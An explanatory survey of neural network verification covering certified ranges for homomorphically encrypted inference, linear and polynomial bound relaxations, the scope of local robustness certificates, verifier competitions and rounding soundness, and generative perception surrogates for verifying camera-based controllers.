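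The larger photograph network shows that tests on unaltered images can miss overflows that small changes would cause. It had no overflows on the 2,000 new photographs, which would rule out a true rate above roughly 0.15% if they were a random sample. Yet the search found that a slight tilt and some faint noise could cause an overflow in 46.7% of them. This figure does not estimate how often a randomly tilted photograph would overflow, because the search looks for the worst tilt and noise. An attacker would gain little by corrupting an answer that only the attacker receives. Kern and colleagues are concerned with honest users, who could send such an image unintentionally.

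They conclude that the larger network's accuracy on these altered photographs is at most 53.3%, since the overflowing ones cannot be decoded. This bound assumes that every overflow ruins the output. They checked the assumption by running a subset of the digit inputs under encryption, and every overflow produced an arithmetic error. However, a photograph that only just leaves its range might still produce a usable output.

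### Proving the ranges layer by layer

The remedy in the same paper is to replace sampled ranges with ranges that provably contain every value the polynomial network can produce. The declared domain is the full input space, for example every image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. The construction works through the network from front to back:

1. Compute bounds on each neuron's pre-activation over all inputs in the declared domain, using a standard verifier.
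2. Fit a polynomial to the activation function on that interval with the Remez algorithm, and bound its largest error ε there.
3. For the purpose of analysing later layers, treat the polynomial as the original activation function plus an unknown error between −ε and ε.
4. Compute the next layer's bounds with those errors included, and repeat.

Step 3 matters because verifiers handle high-degree polynomials poorly. Writing the errors as extra unknowns leaves only ordinary GELUs or ReLUs for the verifier to process. The bounds still cover the polynomial network, because the unknown can equal whatever error the polynomial makes at a given input. An induction over the layers then proves that no input in the declared domain can cause an overflow event.

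In the three-layer network from the previous section, with weights of 1 and biases of 0, each polynomial's inputs stay inside its fitted interval if it is fitted to the range that the approximated layer before it can produce. The best quadratic for ReLU on [−r, r] is off by at most r/16, and a fit on part of that interval can be at least as good. If the network's inputs range from −3 to 3, the first layer's quadratic is off by at most 0.1875, so the second layer receives values between −0.1875 and 3.1875, where the original would send it 0 to 3. A new quadratic fitted to this wider range is off by at most 0.20. The third layer then receives values between −0.20 and 3.39, its quadratic is off by at most 0.21, and the output lies between −0.21 and 3.60.

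Ranges alone say little about how far the two networks differ. In this example the original's output lies between 0 and 3 and the polynomial network's between −0.21 and 3.60, so comparing the two ranges allows a gap of 3.6. Differential verification gets a much better answer by following the gap itself through the layers. The two networks have the same weights and biases, so in a weighted sum the biases cancel and the gap is simply multiplied by the weights. At an activation function, let x be the polynomial network's pre-activation and Δ the gap so far, so that the original's pre-activation is x − Δ. Writing p for the polynomial and σ for the original activation function, the new gap is

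p(x) − σ(x − Δ) = [p(x) − σ(x)] + [σ(x) − σ(x − Δ)].

The first bracket is at most ε in size, and the second is at most the steepest slope of σ times the size of Δ. ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, so in the example the gap is at most 0.19 + 0.20 + 0.21, or about 0.60. Kern and colleagues extended an existing tool, VeryDiff, to do this for polynomials of high degree and for smooth functions such as GELU.

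### What the proof costs

The networks with proved ranges had no overflows in any of the tests, as the theorem guarantees. The credit and digit networks lost no accuracy compared with sampled ranges, and the smaller photograph network went from 69.54% to 69.50%. The larger one fell from 77.28% to 75.13% even with polynomials of degree 247, and with degree 119 it reached only 65.20%.

The polynomials lose accuracy because the proved ranges are wide. A verifier overestimates the range at each layer and the excess accumulates, so the polynomial has to fit values that may never occur. The declared domain widens the ranges further because it includes every possible pattern of static as well as photographs. Kern and colleagues recover much of the accuracy by fitting a separate polynomial for each neuron, which CKKS can evaluate as efficiently as a shared one. On the digit network at degree 100,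 this made the proved gap at least 18 times smaller than using one polynomial per layer did. A smooth activation function also helps. By degree 40, GELU networks with proved ranges had errors on sample data no larger than those of ReLU networks with sampled ranges.

For the larger photograph network, the proved bound on the gap to the original is 18.64, which is weak because the network's outputs on sample data run from −14.7 to 20.3. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so if each score can move by 18.64, the winner is certain to stay the same only when it leads by more than 37.28. That lead is larger than the observed spread of 35, so the bound guarantees none of the predictions in the sample. The corresponding lead is 1.86 for the smaller photograph network and about 0.0006 for a digit classifier of the same kind. The bound also predicts accuracy poorly. A ReLU version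 of the larger network has a proved bound of 111.40, yet its accuracy was 76.31%, compared with 76.30% for the original.

The proof rules out overflows in this network, but only testing supports the claim that its predictions are still good. Much larger networks lack even a proof against overflows. Kern and colleagues expect loose bounds on deeper networks unless designers also build in bootstrapping and reduce its noise. The encrypted Llama-3-8B of September 2026 still relies on sampled ranges.

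### Earlier certified methods

*Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of treating each polynomial's error as an extra input to the network. Its method, LiGAR, starts from a permitted error at the output and divides it among the neurons. It estimates a sensitivity L for each neuron, the most the output can change per unit of error at that neuron. It then looks for the polynomials with the lowest total degree whose errors, each multiplied by its L, add up to no more than the permitted output error. For ReLU, keeping a neuron's error within ε takes a degree of roughly C/ε, where C depends on the neuron's range. If no other limit applies, the best choice makes ε proportional to √(C/L), so a neuron with four times the L and the same C gets half the error and twice the degree.

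Because the ranges and sensitivities depend on the errors, LiGAR repeats the calculation with tighter estimates, and settles after 20 to 30 rounds. Its guarantee is much narrower than the 2026 method's. In the experiments, the declared domain was a set of small boxes around 1,000 MNIST training images, so a USPS digit would normally fall outside it. LiGAR computes only the degrees of the polynomials, not their coefficients. Manino and colleagues tested the network with simulated errors because the available software for fitting the polynomials was numerically unstable. With the output error guaranteed to be at most 0.01, the largest error they saw on 10,000 test images was between 0.000006 and 0.0007, depending on the size of the boxes. They called this conservatism a major obstacle to using worst-case methods in practice.

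*Certified Error Analysis of Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Networks* (Kern, Manino and Sinz, 2025) presents ZONOPOLY, which does compute the coefficients and proves tighter bounds than LiGAR. It tracks ranges with zonotopes, shapes that record which values depend on the same inputs and so avoid some of the overestimation in interval arithmetic. Like LiGAR, it handles only ReLU networks, and neither method was published with a demonstration that its bounds hold in a working CKKS program.

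On a ReLU digit classifier that both methods can handle, the 2026 method's proved gap is only about 1.2 times smaller than ZONOPOLY's. Switching from ReLU to GELU made far more difference. Of the two digit classifiers compared in the previous section, the GELU one has a proved gap about 9,500 times smaller, though the two were trained separately.

### What the proof assumes about the input

The theorem covers the polynomial network and assumes that the numerically computed error of each polynomial is correct. It also assumes exact arithmetic, so it omits the small random noise that CKKS adds to every encrypted computation. In tests on the photograph networks, this noise changed the outputs by about 0.0001. In the lecture slides *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, Manino (2026) says that the noise "might still cause overflows" and leaves the question to future work.

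In the slides, the input space is [0, 1]ᵈ, so each of the d input numbers lies between 0 and 1. The proof covers any data in that space, whatever its source, so switching from MNIST to USPS causes no overflows in the certified network, although the network may still misread a digit. But the server receives the input encrypted and cannot check its range, so the client has to check it before encryption. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a client's software fails to divide by 255, the network receives values up to 255 times larger than the proof allows, and the server processes them as usual. Credit data can fail less obviously, even with correct software and honest answers on the form. If the scaling to [0, 1] uses the smallest and largest values in the original dataset, a new applicant with a more extreme value on any feature lies outside the declared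 domain.

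## Straight-line bounds that hold only inside a box

The encryption method of Kern and colleagues needs a verifier to prove its ranges by bounding every pre-activation in a network. Most leading verifiers compute such bounds by linear relaxation, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. Anything a verifier proves with these lines also holds for the network, but only while each pre-activation stays within the interval for which the verifier computed them.

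### One neuron between two lines

A verifier starts from the declared domain, usually a box that gives a range for each input number. For each neuron, it works out an interval [l, u] that contains the pre-activation z for every input in the box. If l is zero or more, ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is zero or less, it returns 0, so a single line matches the neuron exactly. Otherwise the bend lies inside the interval and the verifier needs two lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the usual choice:

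λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l))(z − l),

where the verifier may pick any slope λ from 0 to 1.

For the interval [−1, 2], the upper line is (2/3)(z + 1). It meets ReLU at both ends, at 0 when z = −1 and at 2 when z = 2. Since the line rises, its largest value in the interval is 2, which proves that the neuron's output is at most 2. The gap is widest at the bend, z = 0, where the line is at 2/3 and ReLU is 0.

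The upper line lies below ReLU at every point outside the interval [−1, 2]. At z = 5 it gives 4 but the neuron returns 5, and at z = −3 it gives −1.33 but the neuron returns 0. The shortfall grows by 1/3 for each unit above 2 and by 2/3 for each unit below −1. A polynomial's error grows much faster, but any shortfall makes the upper bound false. The lower line remains a valid bound outside the interval, because ReLU(z) is at least λz for every z.

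### From the lines to the output

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 2 and two hidden neurons. Neuron A computes ReLU(x), neuron B computes ReLU(x − 1), and the output is A minus B. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.2.

Interval arithmetic puts A between 0 and 2 and B between 0 and 1, so it can only prove that the output is at most 2. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two widely used relaxation methods, do better because they keep each bound as a formula in earlier variables. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes lines until only the network's inputs remain. Here the output is at most A's upper line minus B's lower line:

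(2/3)(x + 1) − λ(x − 1).

With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the largest value of this formula on the box is still 2. With λ = 2/3, the x terms cancel and the bound is 4/3. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, but in this example no slope gives a bound below 4/3.

The verifier then has to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or more, A equals x exactly, and B's lower line with slope 1 gives an output of at most x − (x − 1) = 1. If x is negative, both neurons return 0. The output is below 1.2 in both cases, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. Given enough time, it can settle any such question about a ReLU network. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so α,β-CROWN bounds thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

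In a deeper network, the intervals for later layers come from bounds on earlier ones, so every straight-line bound depends on the input box. An input outside the box can push some neurons out of their intervals and leave others inside, and the final formula doesn't show which neurons are outside.

A bound can still hold outside its box. At x = 5, A's upper line is false, but the toy network's output is 1, which is below the bound of 4/3. The bound holds there because of this particular network, and the proof gives no reason to expect it.

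### Loose bounds cost proofs

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Two Approximations*, explain that linear bounds are sound only if each neuron's interval contains every pre-activation that can occur. Finding the exact range is as hard as the verification problem, so verifiers use intervals that are wider than necessary. In a small example with sigmoid neurons, one output ranges from 0.127 to 0.392, but the linear bounds give 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider.

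At worst, this looseness makes a verifier return "unknown" for a true property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found an extreme case when they split a verifier's work between two graphics processors and used cruder intervals for some layers to save memory. On their deepest test network, the bounds moved by up to 792. These bounds were useless for most purposes but still sound, because they contained the original bounds.

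With more computing time, a verifier can often tighten a loose bound by splitting the problem into more cases or choosing better slopes. But an input outside the box needs a new proof for a larger box, however long the verifier runs. The new proof is usually harder because the larger box widens the intervals.

Narrow intervals therefore help verification, but getting them by sampling can be unsafe. DualApp, a tool by Xue and colleagues, uses samples safely. It runs the network on sampled inputs to see where each pre-activation tends to fall, and draws lines that fit closely there. It then checks that the lines also hold on the full, proved interval, and draws ordinary ones if they do not. A bad sample can therefore make the bounds looser but not wrong. Xue and colleagues report that DualApp increased the share of images with a robustness proof by 100% to 1,000% compared with earlier methods.

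### Polynomial enclosures in feedback loops

An enclosure can also be curved. Kern and Sinz note in the appendix to *Abstract Interpretation of ReLU Neural Networks with Optimizable Polynomial Relaxations* that shifting any polynomial up or down far enough turns it into a valid bound. For example, the best quadratic for ReLU on [−3, 3] stays within 3/16 of it, so adding 3/16 to the quadratic gives an upper bound on that interval and subtracting 3/16 gives a lower one.

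*BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, uses Bernstein polynomials, which blend a function's values at evenly spaced points of an interval. For ReLU on [−1, 2], the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is t + t², where t = (z + 1)/3 for input z. It lies above ReLU on this interval by at most 4/9, compared with 2/3 for the straight line joining ReLU's endpoints.

They also derive the best quadratic lower bound that touches ReLU at zero. On [−1, 1] it is (z² + z)/2, and the area between it and ReLU is a third of the area for the best straight lower bound. But unlike the straight line, which holds everywhere, the quadratic fails outside this interval. At z = 2 it equals 3, while ReLU equals 2.

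Curved bounds take more work to compute. In Kern and Sinz's tests on handwritten digits, one pass took at most 0.39 seconds with 50 variable pixels, and between 19 and 47 seconds with 500. Curved bounds are therefore better suited to controllers, which often have only a few inputs.

Verifying a controller means following a loop, because each command changes the state that the controller reads next. *POLAR* describes a framework for this that uses Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error over a stated domain. Adding two of them adds both parts, so remainders of ±0.1 and ±0.2 become ±0.3. The method works as follows:

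1. Take the set of states in which the system may begin the current control step.
2. Pass this set through the network. At each layer, bound the pre-activations, build a Bernstein polynomial for exactly that range, and compute a remainder that covers its error.
3. Put the enclosure of possible commands into the system's equations of motion, and enclose every state it can reach before the next control step.
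4. Use the states at the end of the step as the new starting set, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The remainder in step 2 is a proved bound, even though it is computed from samples. The method measures the error at m evenly spaced points and adds an allowance of L × (u − l)/m for the gaps between them, where L is the activation function's steepest slope. For ReLU on [−1, 2] with 300 points, the allowance is 0.01.

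Fitting each polynomial to its own range greatly reduces the remainder. In a small sigmoid network, ordinary Taylor expansions gave remainders of about 10²³ in the first hidden layer, while Bernstein polynomials fitted this way gave a remainder of ±0.132 at the output.

Recomputing the domain keeps every pre-activation in range as long as the system follows its equations. Suppose each control step changes the state from x to x − ½ReLU(x), and the initial state lies in [−1, 2]. Linear bounds prove that the state lies in [−1, 1] after one step. The second step therefore uses a new upper line, ½(z + 1), which bounds ReLU on that narrower interval. If a gust of wind then pushes the state from 1 to 1.5, the neuron returns 1.5 but the line gives only 1.25, so the bound fails even though 1.5 was within the initial range.

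The guarantee in *POLAR* covers only the chosen number of steps, and it assumes that the system starts in the stated set and that the equations describe its motion correctly. Those equations have no term for disturbances such as wind. An analyst can add wind as another unknown with a maximum strength, but the computed sets then become wider, and the proof depends on the wind staying below that maximum.

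### What a local certificate covers

A local robustness certificate proves that a network is robust in a small neighbourhood of one test image. Ladner and colleagues list results for classifiers trained to be easy to certify, each checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images. The table shows the narrower of the two networks for each setting. TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, is a collection of small colour photographs.

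| Test images | Largest change to each pixel value | Classified correctly | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each stored as one of 256 brightness levels. A change of 2/255 lets each number move by two levels in either direction, so one certificate can cover up to 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. That is about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible images of that size. This fraction exaggerates the problem, since nearly all possible images look like static, but everyday changes also take images outside the certified range. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the numbers along any sharp edge by far more than two levels.

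Some certificates cover physical changes instead. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognizes an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a trained image generator to model slant in handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only images the generator can produce.

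The safeNLP benchmark for text classifiers converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around several rewordings of each sentence. The classifier must give every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A new rewording may fall outside its box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

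Proofs can cover much more when there are few inputs. The cersyve benchmark contains control systems with two to six state variables, and its properties must hold throughout a bounded state space. The best tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

Natural distribution shift can move inputs far outside the neighbourhoods of test images. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of traffic-sign classifiers trained on German signs. The most accurate one classified 96.45% of German signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs, even though the test kept only the classes that the countries share. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not certified robustness. No tool produced a proof for any of the 45 robustness questions about these classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples. The drop in accuracy still shows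 how much can change between two sets of real photographs, while a certificate covers only small changes to one photograph.

Running the verifier again on each new photograph would solve only part of this problem. The correct label for a new photograph is unknown when the system is in use, so the verifier can prove only that the classifier gives nearby images the same label as that photograph. A classifier that misreads a Chinese sign with high confidence could pass that test.

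### The dispute over what a certificate promises

When a certified network makes a mistake outside the declared domain, one can argue either that the certificate has failed or that people have read too much into it. The case for the certificate starts from its wording. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe formal verification as a proof about every input in a specified region. An error outside that region doesn't contradict the proof.

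Szász and colleagues say that the ultimate goal of verification is to guarantee the safety of deployed networks, and they judge existing verifiers by that goal. Their criticism concerns computer arithmetic, but the same standard would count against a certificate that covers few of the inputs a network receives in use.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that have a perfect local certificate inside a box but can behave arbitrarily outside it. Each consists of a small front end followed by a larger network. For a single input x and the interval [−1, 2], the front end can compute ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 2), which is 0 throughout the interval, so the larger network's output is constant there. At x = 5 the front end returns 3, and the larger network's output can be anything. Troxell, Alexandr and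 colleagues built these networks to test verifiers. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to change so abruptly at the edge of a box, but the certificate alone can't rule it out.

Broad interpretations of verification results are easy to find. The paper proposing safeNLP suggests that verified models could filter inputs to a larger language system. Its proofs cover boxes around sentences in two datasets, but a filter in use would receive other sentences. Ordinary testing would have to show that the filter can be trusted on those.

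The defenders are right about the theorem, and a safety argument that uses it but leaves out the condition on the inputs is itself at fault. But equally valid certificates can differ greatly in their direct value for safety. A collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu takes five physical quantities as input, so a proof can cover a range of real flight situations, and a program can check whether the aircraft is in that range. A certificate for the neighbourhood of an old test photograph has much less direct value, because that neighbourhood will probably never contain a photograph that the system receives in use.

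Local certificates can also serve as statistical evidence. If 66.04% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images have a certificate, then about 65% to 67% of new images from the same source should be certifiable. Like other average-case arguments, this one is weaker under distribution shift. For example, certified accuracy on German signs doesn't predict certified accuracy on Chinese ones.

### Testing the verifiers

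Both sides assume that the verifier's proofs are correct. The annual competition tests this, and it grew from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 in 2026. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that guesses needs more than 15 correct answers for every mistake to finish with a positive score.

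In the 2026 regular track, a new tool called Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It had no incorrect results. The single error by α,β-CROWN was in SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, which the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed for the competition. On its 60 questions, the leading tools performed as follows:

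| Tool | Proofs | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

Tools receive penalties both for false proofs and for claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The second kind explains much of the poor result of Agate, the early implementation with 955 penalties. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. False proofs are more serious because they could put an unsafe network into service, while invalid counterexamples waste an engineer's time.

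False proofs are also harder to detect. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when an extensive search finds no violation. Such a search is not a proof, and SobolBox's developer describes these results as unsound. The tool gave 204 such answers and received two penalties, so the method is often right.

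Troxell and colleagues do the opposite of SoundnessBench and build networks that are certain to meet the requirement, so any counterexample a verifier reports is false. One construction uses pairs of neurons that receive the same number s with different biases, b and a smaller c. Since ReLU never decreases, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can't be negative. The toy network above is one such pair, with b = 0 and c = −1. Its output is never below 0, but straight-line bounds can show only that it is at least −1/3, because they are computed for each neuron separately. With many pairs, these errors add up and make the requirement hard to prove, even though it holds.

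Their tests of five leading verifiers found a bug in one implementation and several problems with numerical tolerances. Tolerances had also caused trouble in the competition, where earlier rules accepted a counterexample that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. One tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the answer doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in close cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

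### Exact proofs and rounded programs

Because of this dependence on software, a proof can fail even for an input inside the declared domain. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed programs round their numbers. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, has 53 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent odd integers above 2⁵³.

Szász and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1. A program that works from left to right adds 1 to 2⁵³, rounds the result back to 2⁵³, subtracts 2⁵³ and returns 0. A program that subtracts before adding 1 returns 1. Neural networks compute long sums in every layer, and the order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel processors, the order can change from one run to the next.

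Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. For the sum above, a verifier that works from left to right gets an interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 after the addition, and from 0 to 2 at the end, which contains both possible results. A verifier that subtracts before adding 1 gets the interval from 1 to 1. This correctly bounds the exact answer but excludes the 0 that a program working from left to right would return.

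Szász and colleagues designed their adversarial networks to exploit such differences. In ordinary networks the numbers are much smaller and the rounding errors are usually tiny, so a proof with a comfortable margin is likely to hold, though one with almost no margin might not.

One remedy they suggest is to keep the deployment environment constant. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule never change, a verifier can follow the same steps as the program, and its bounds will cover the program's real output. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. If the order can vary, they suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard.

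A cruder bound avoids that search. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error of a sum of n numbers in double precision is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order they are added in. For the sum above, this allows an error of about 4, which covers both 0 and 1. A verifier could add this allowance at every neuron, plus one for rounding in the multiplications. Its bounds would be looser, so it would return "unknown" more often, but it would no longer exclude results that the program can produce.

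Another option is to verify the program's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how seven general software verifiers performed on 912 neural network programs, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. About 85% of the answers were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one verifier, PeSCo, declared 10 unsafe programs safe. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 programs.

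## Learned models that replace the camera

Every proof so far has started from a declared domain that somebody could write down, such as a box of pixel values. That is much harder for a controller that steers by camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that taxis an aircraft using 8 × 16 greyscale images of the runway, or 128 numbers, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The network's declared domain should contain every image that looks like a runway seen from the wing, but no formula separates those images from the rest.

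The feedback loop makes this harder, because a proof about the aircraft's path must account for which images each position can produce. Verifiers for such loops usually divide the input space into cells. Dividing two inputs into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells, but dividing 128 pixels into only two intervals each gives about 3 × 10³⁸.

A perception surrogate avoids both problems. It is a trained network that takes the aircraft's state and a few extra numbers, called latents, and returns an image. The surrogate approximates the camera and the scene in front of it, and the analyst feeds the surrogate's images into the unchanged controller network. In the taxiing problem, the combined network maps only four inputs to a steering command, so existing verifiers for controllers with few inputs can handle it.

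### The taxiing aircraft

The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained the surrogate as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Most verifiers could not handle the resulting generator, so the team trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate it. The proof therefore relies on three successive approximations of the camera: the simulator, the generator and the smaller network.

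Two latents represent what the state leaves out, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects whether a centreline dash is in view. In training, each latent ranged from −1 to 1. The generator often produced flawed images near the edges of that range, so the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8 for each, which is 64% of the area of the training range.

For each cell of states, the verifier bounded the steering commands that any state in the cell and any pair of latents in the box could produce. It then listed the cells the aircraft could enter next and repeated the process. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds.

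They also measured how well the generator covers the training images by finding the closest image it can produce to each one. The worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence about that stretch of runway as the simulator draws it, but it doesn't cover other weather or times of day, such as rain or dusk, which the team left to future work.

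### Errors that build up around the loop

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) found that this method greatly overestimates where the system can go. One reason is that it bounds the steering command separately from the position, which loses the link between them, as interval arithmetic does. Their remedy, composition, adds the equations of motion to the combined network so the verifier can track how the steering command depends on the position.

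The other reason is that the method rounds its result outward to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be in an emergency braking system, where a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. A 100 × 100 grid divides these into cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car in the slowest and most distant cell moves at most 1.5 cm per step. But each step's rounding adds another cell, 0.6 m closer to the stopped vehicle, so the enclosure reaches that vehicle within about five seconds of simulated time.

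Unrolling reduces this error by joining copies of the network for several steps and rounding only after the last one. The method proved no cells safe without unrolling, 384 with two steps, and 2,669 with three. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 of the 10,000 undecided. Unrolling further made the network too large to analyze in practice.

The greyscale generator for this benchmark has four latents. Cai and colleagues list them as draws from a standard normal distribution, which mostly gives values between −2 and 2, but the proofs cover only values from −0.01 to 0.01. A random draw puts all four latents in that range about four times in a billion. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the scene's variation the proofs miss, because different latents may produce similar images. Nobody can tell from the numbers which weather or lighting the range includes.

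### Latents that stand for physical conditions

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address this by giving the latents a physical meaning. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a robot or vehicle would observe. Theirs produces a colour image for the braking system as follows:

1. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse 4 × 4 grid with 32 channels.
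2. Three further stages each double the resolution, ending at 32 × 32 pixels.
3. The latent z rescales and shifts each channel h, giving (1 + γ(z))h + β(z), where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. This happens once before the final convolution and again on the image itself.
4. A tanh function keeps the pixel values in range.

The state therefore determines the geometry of the scene, and the latent changes its appearance. The colour model has one latent, the sun's altitude, which runs from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. Verifiers can bound all of these operations, including the product in step 3. Akinwande and colleagues trained the model on simulated drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and kept 50 of the 240 drives for testing.

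They report two measures of fidelity. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical difference between two images' pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns in small windows of the images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The table compares their models with the earlier generators on frames held out from the world models' training.

| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
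|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Small GAN of Katz, Corso and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

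The taxiing comparison is the most convincing, because the older generator derives from one trained on the same frames and still did worse. On the colour braking frames, the world model received each frame's sun altitude, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. These frames also came from simulated drives that Akinwande and colleagues recorded themselves. These advantages may explain part of the gap.

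Even the better colour model has an RMSE of 0.118, or about 30 of the 255 brightness steps. The local robustness certificates in the previous section allowed changes of at most 8, so a certificate of that kind around a generated frame would typically not cover the simulator's frame for the same state.

### What the verifier resolved

Akinwande and colleagues also built a stronger verifier. It first samples thousands of starting points in each cell and checks for crashes. It then tries to prove the cells where it found none safe by bounding the car's path forward from the start, splitting hard cases, unrolling several steps, and working backward from a crash.

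| Braking system and surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new verifier thus settled the whole greyscale benchmark, including the 38% of cells that had been undecided, almost all of which turned out to be safe. This is an advance in verification, but the verifier used the old GAN with its tiny latent box, so the proofs establish nothing more about a camera than they did before.

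On the colour version, the verifier resolved almost 82% of the cells as either safe or unsafe, but it proved only 47% safe. It had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Most of the crashes are physically unavoidable. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from about 31.5% of the state space.

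The benchmark's released controller estimates distance with an attention network. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network for the colour result, because attention networks are hard for verifiers to bound. In a separate test with a budget of 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. But the attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional one.

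### What "verified" means here

The surrogate g generates images from latents in the box Z. A cell counts as verified if the car always stops before it reaches the obstacle, whatever its starting state in the cell and whatever the sequence of latents from Z. The latent may take a new value at every step, so the proof covers even sudden changes in the sun's position. It covers every image that g can produce from Z, and no others.

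To apply the result to a real camera, the analyst must also assume that, at every state the car can reach and in every real condition, the controller responds to the camera's image as it would to some generated image g(s, z) of the same state s, with z in Z. If this holds and the equations of motion are right, each real step is also a possible step of the surrogate system, so the proof covers the real car's path. The images themselves don't have to match, and in general they can't. With one latent, the generated images for a given distance form a curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a real frame will almost never lie exactly on it.

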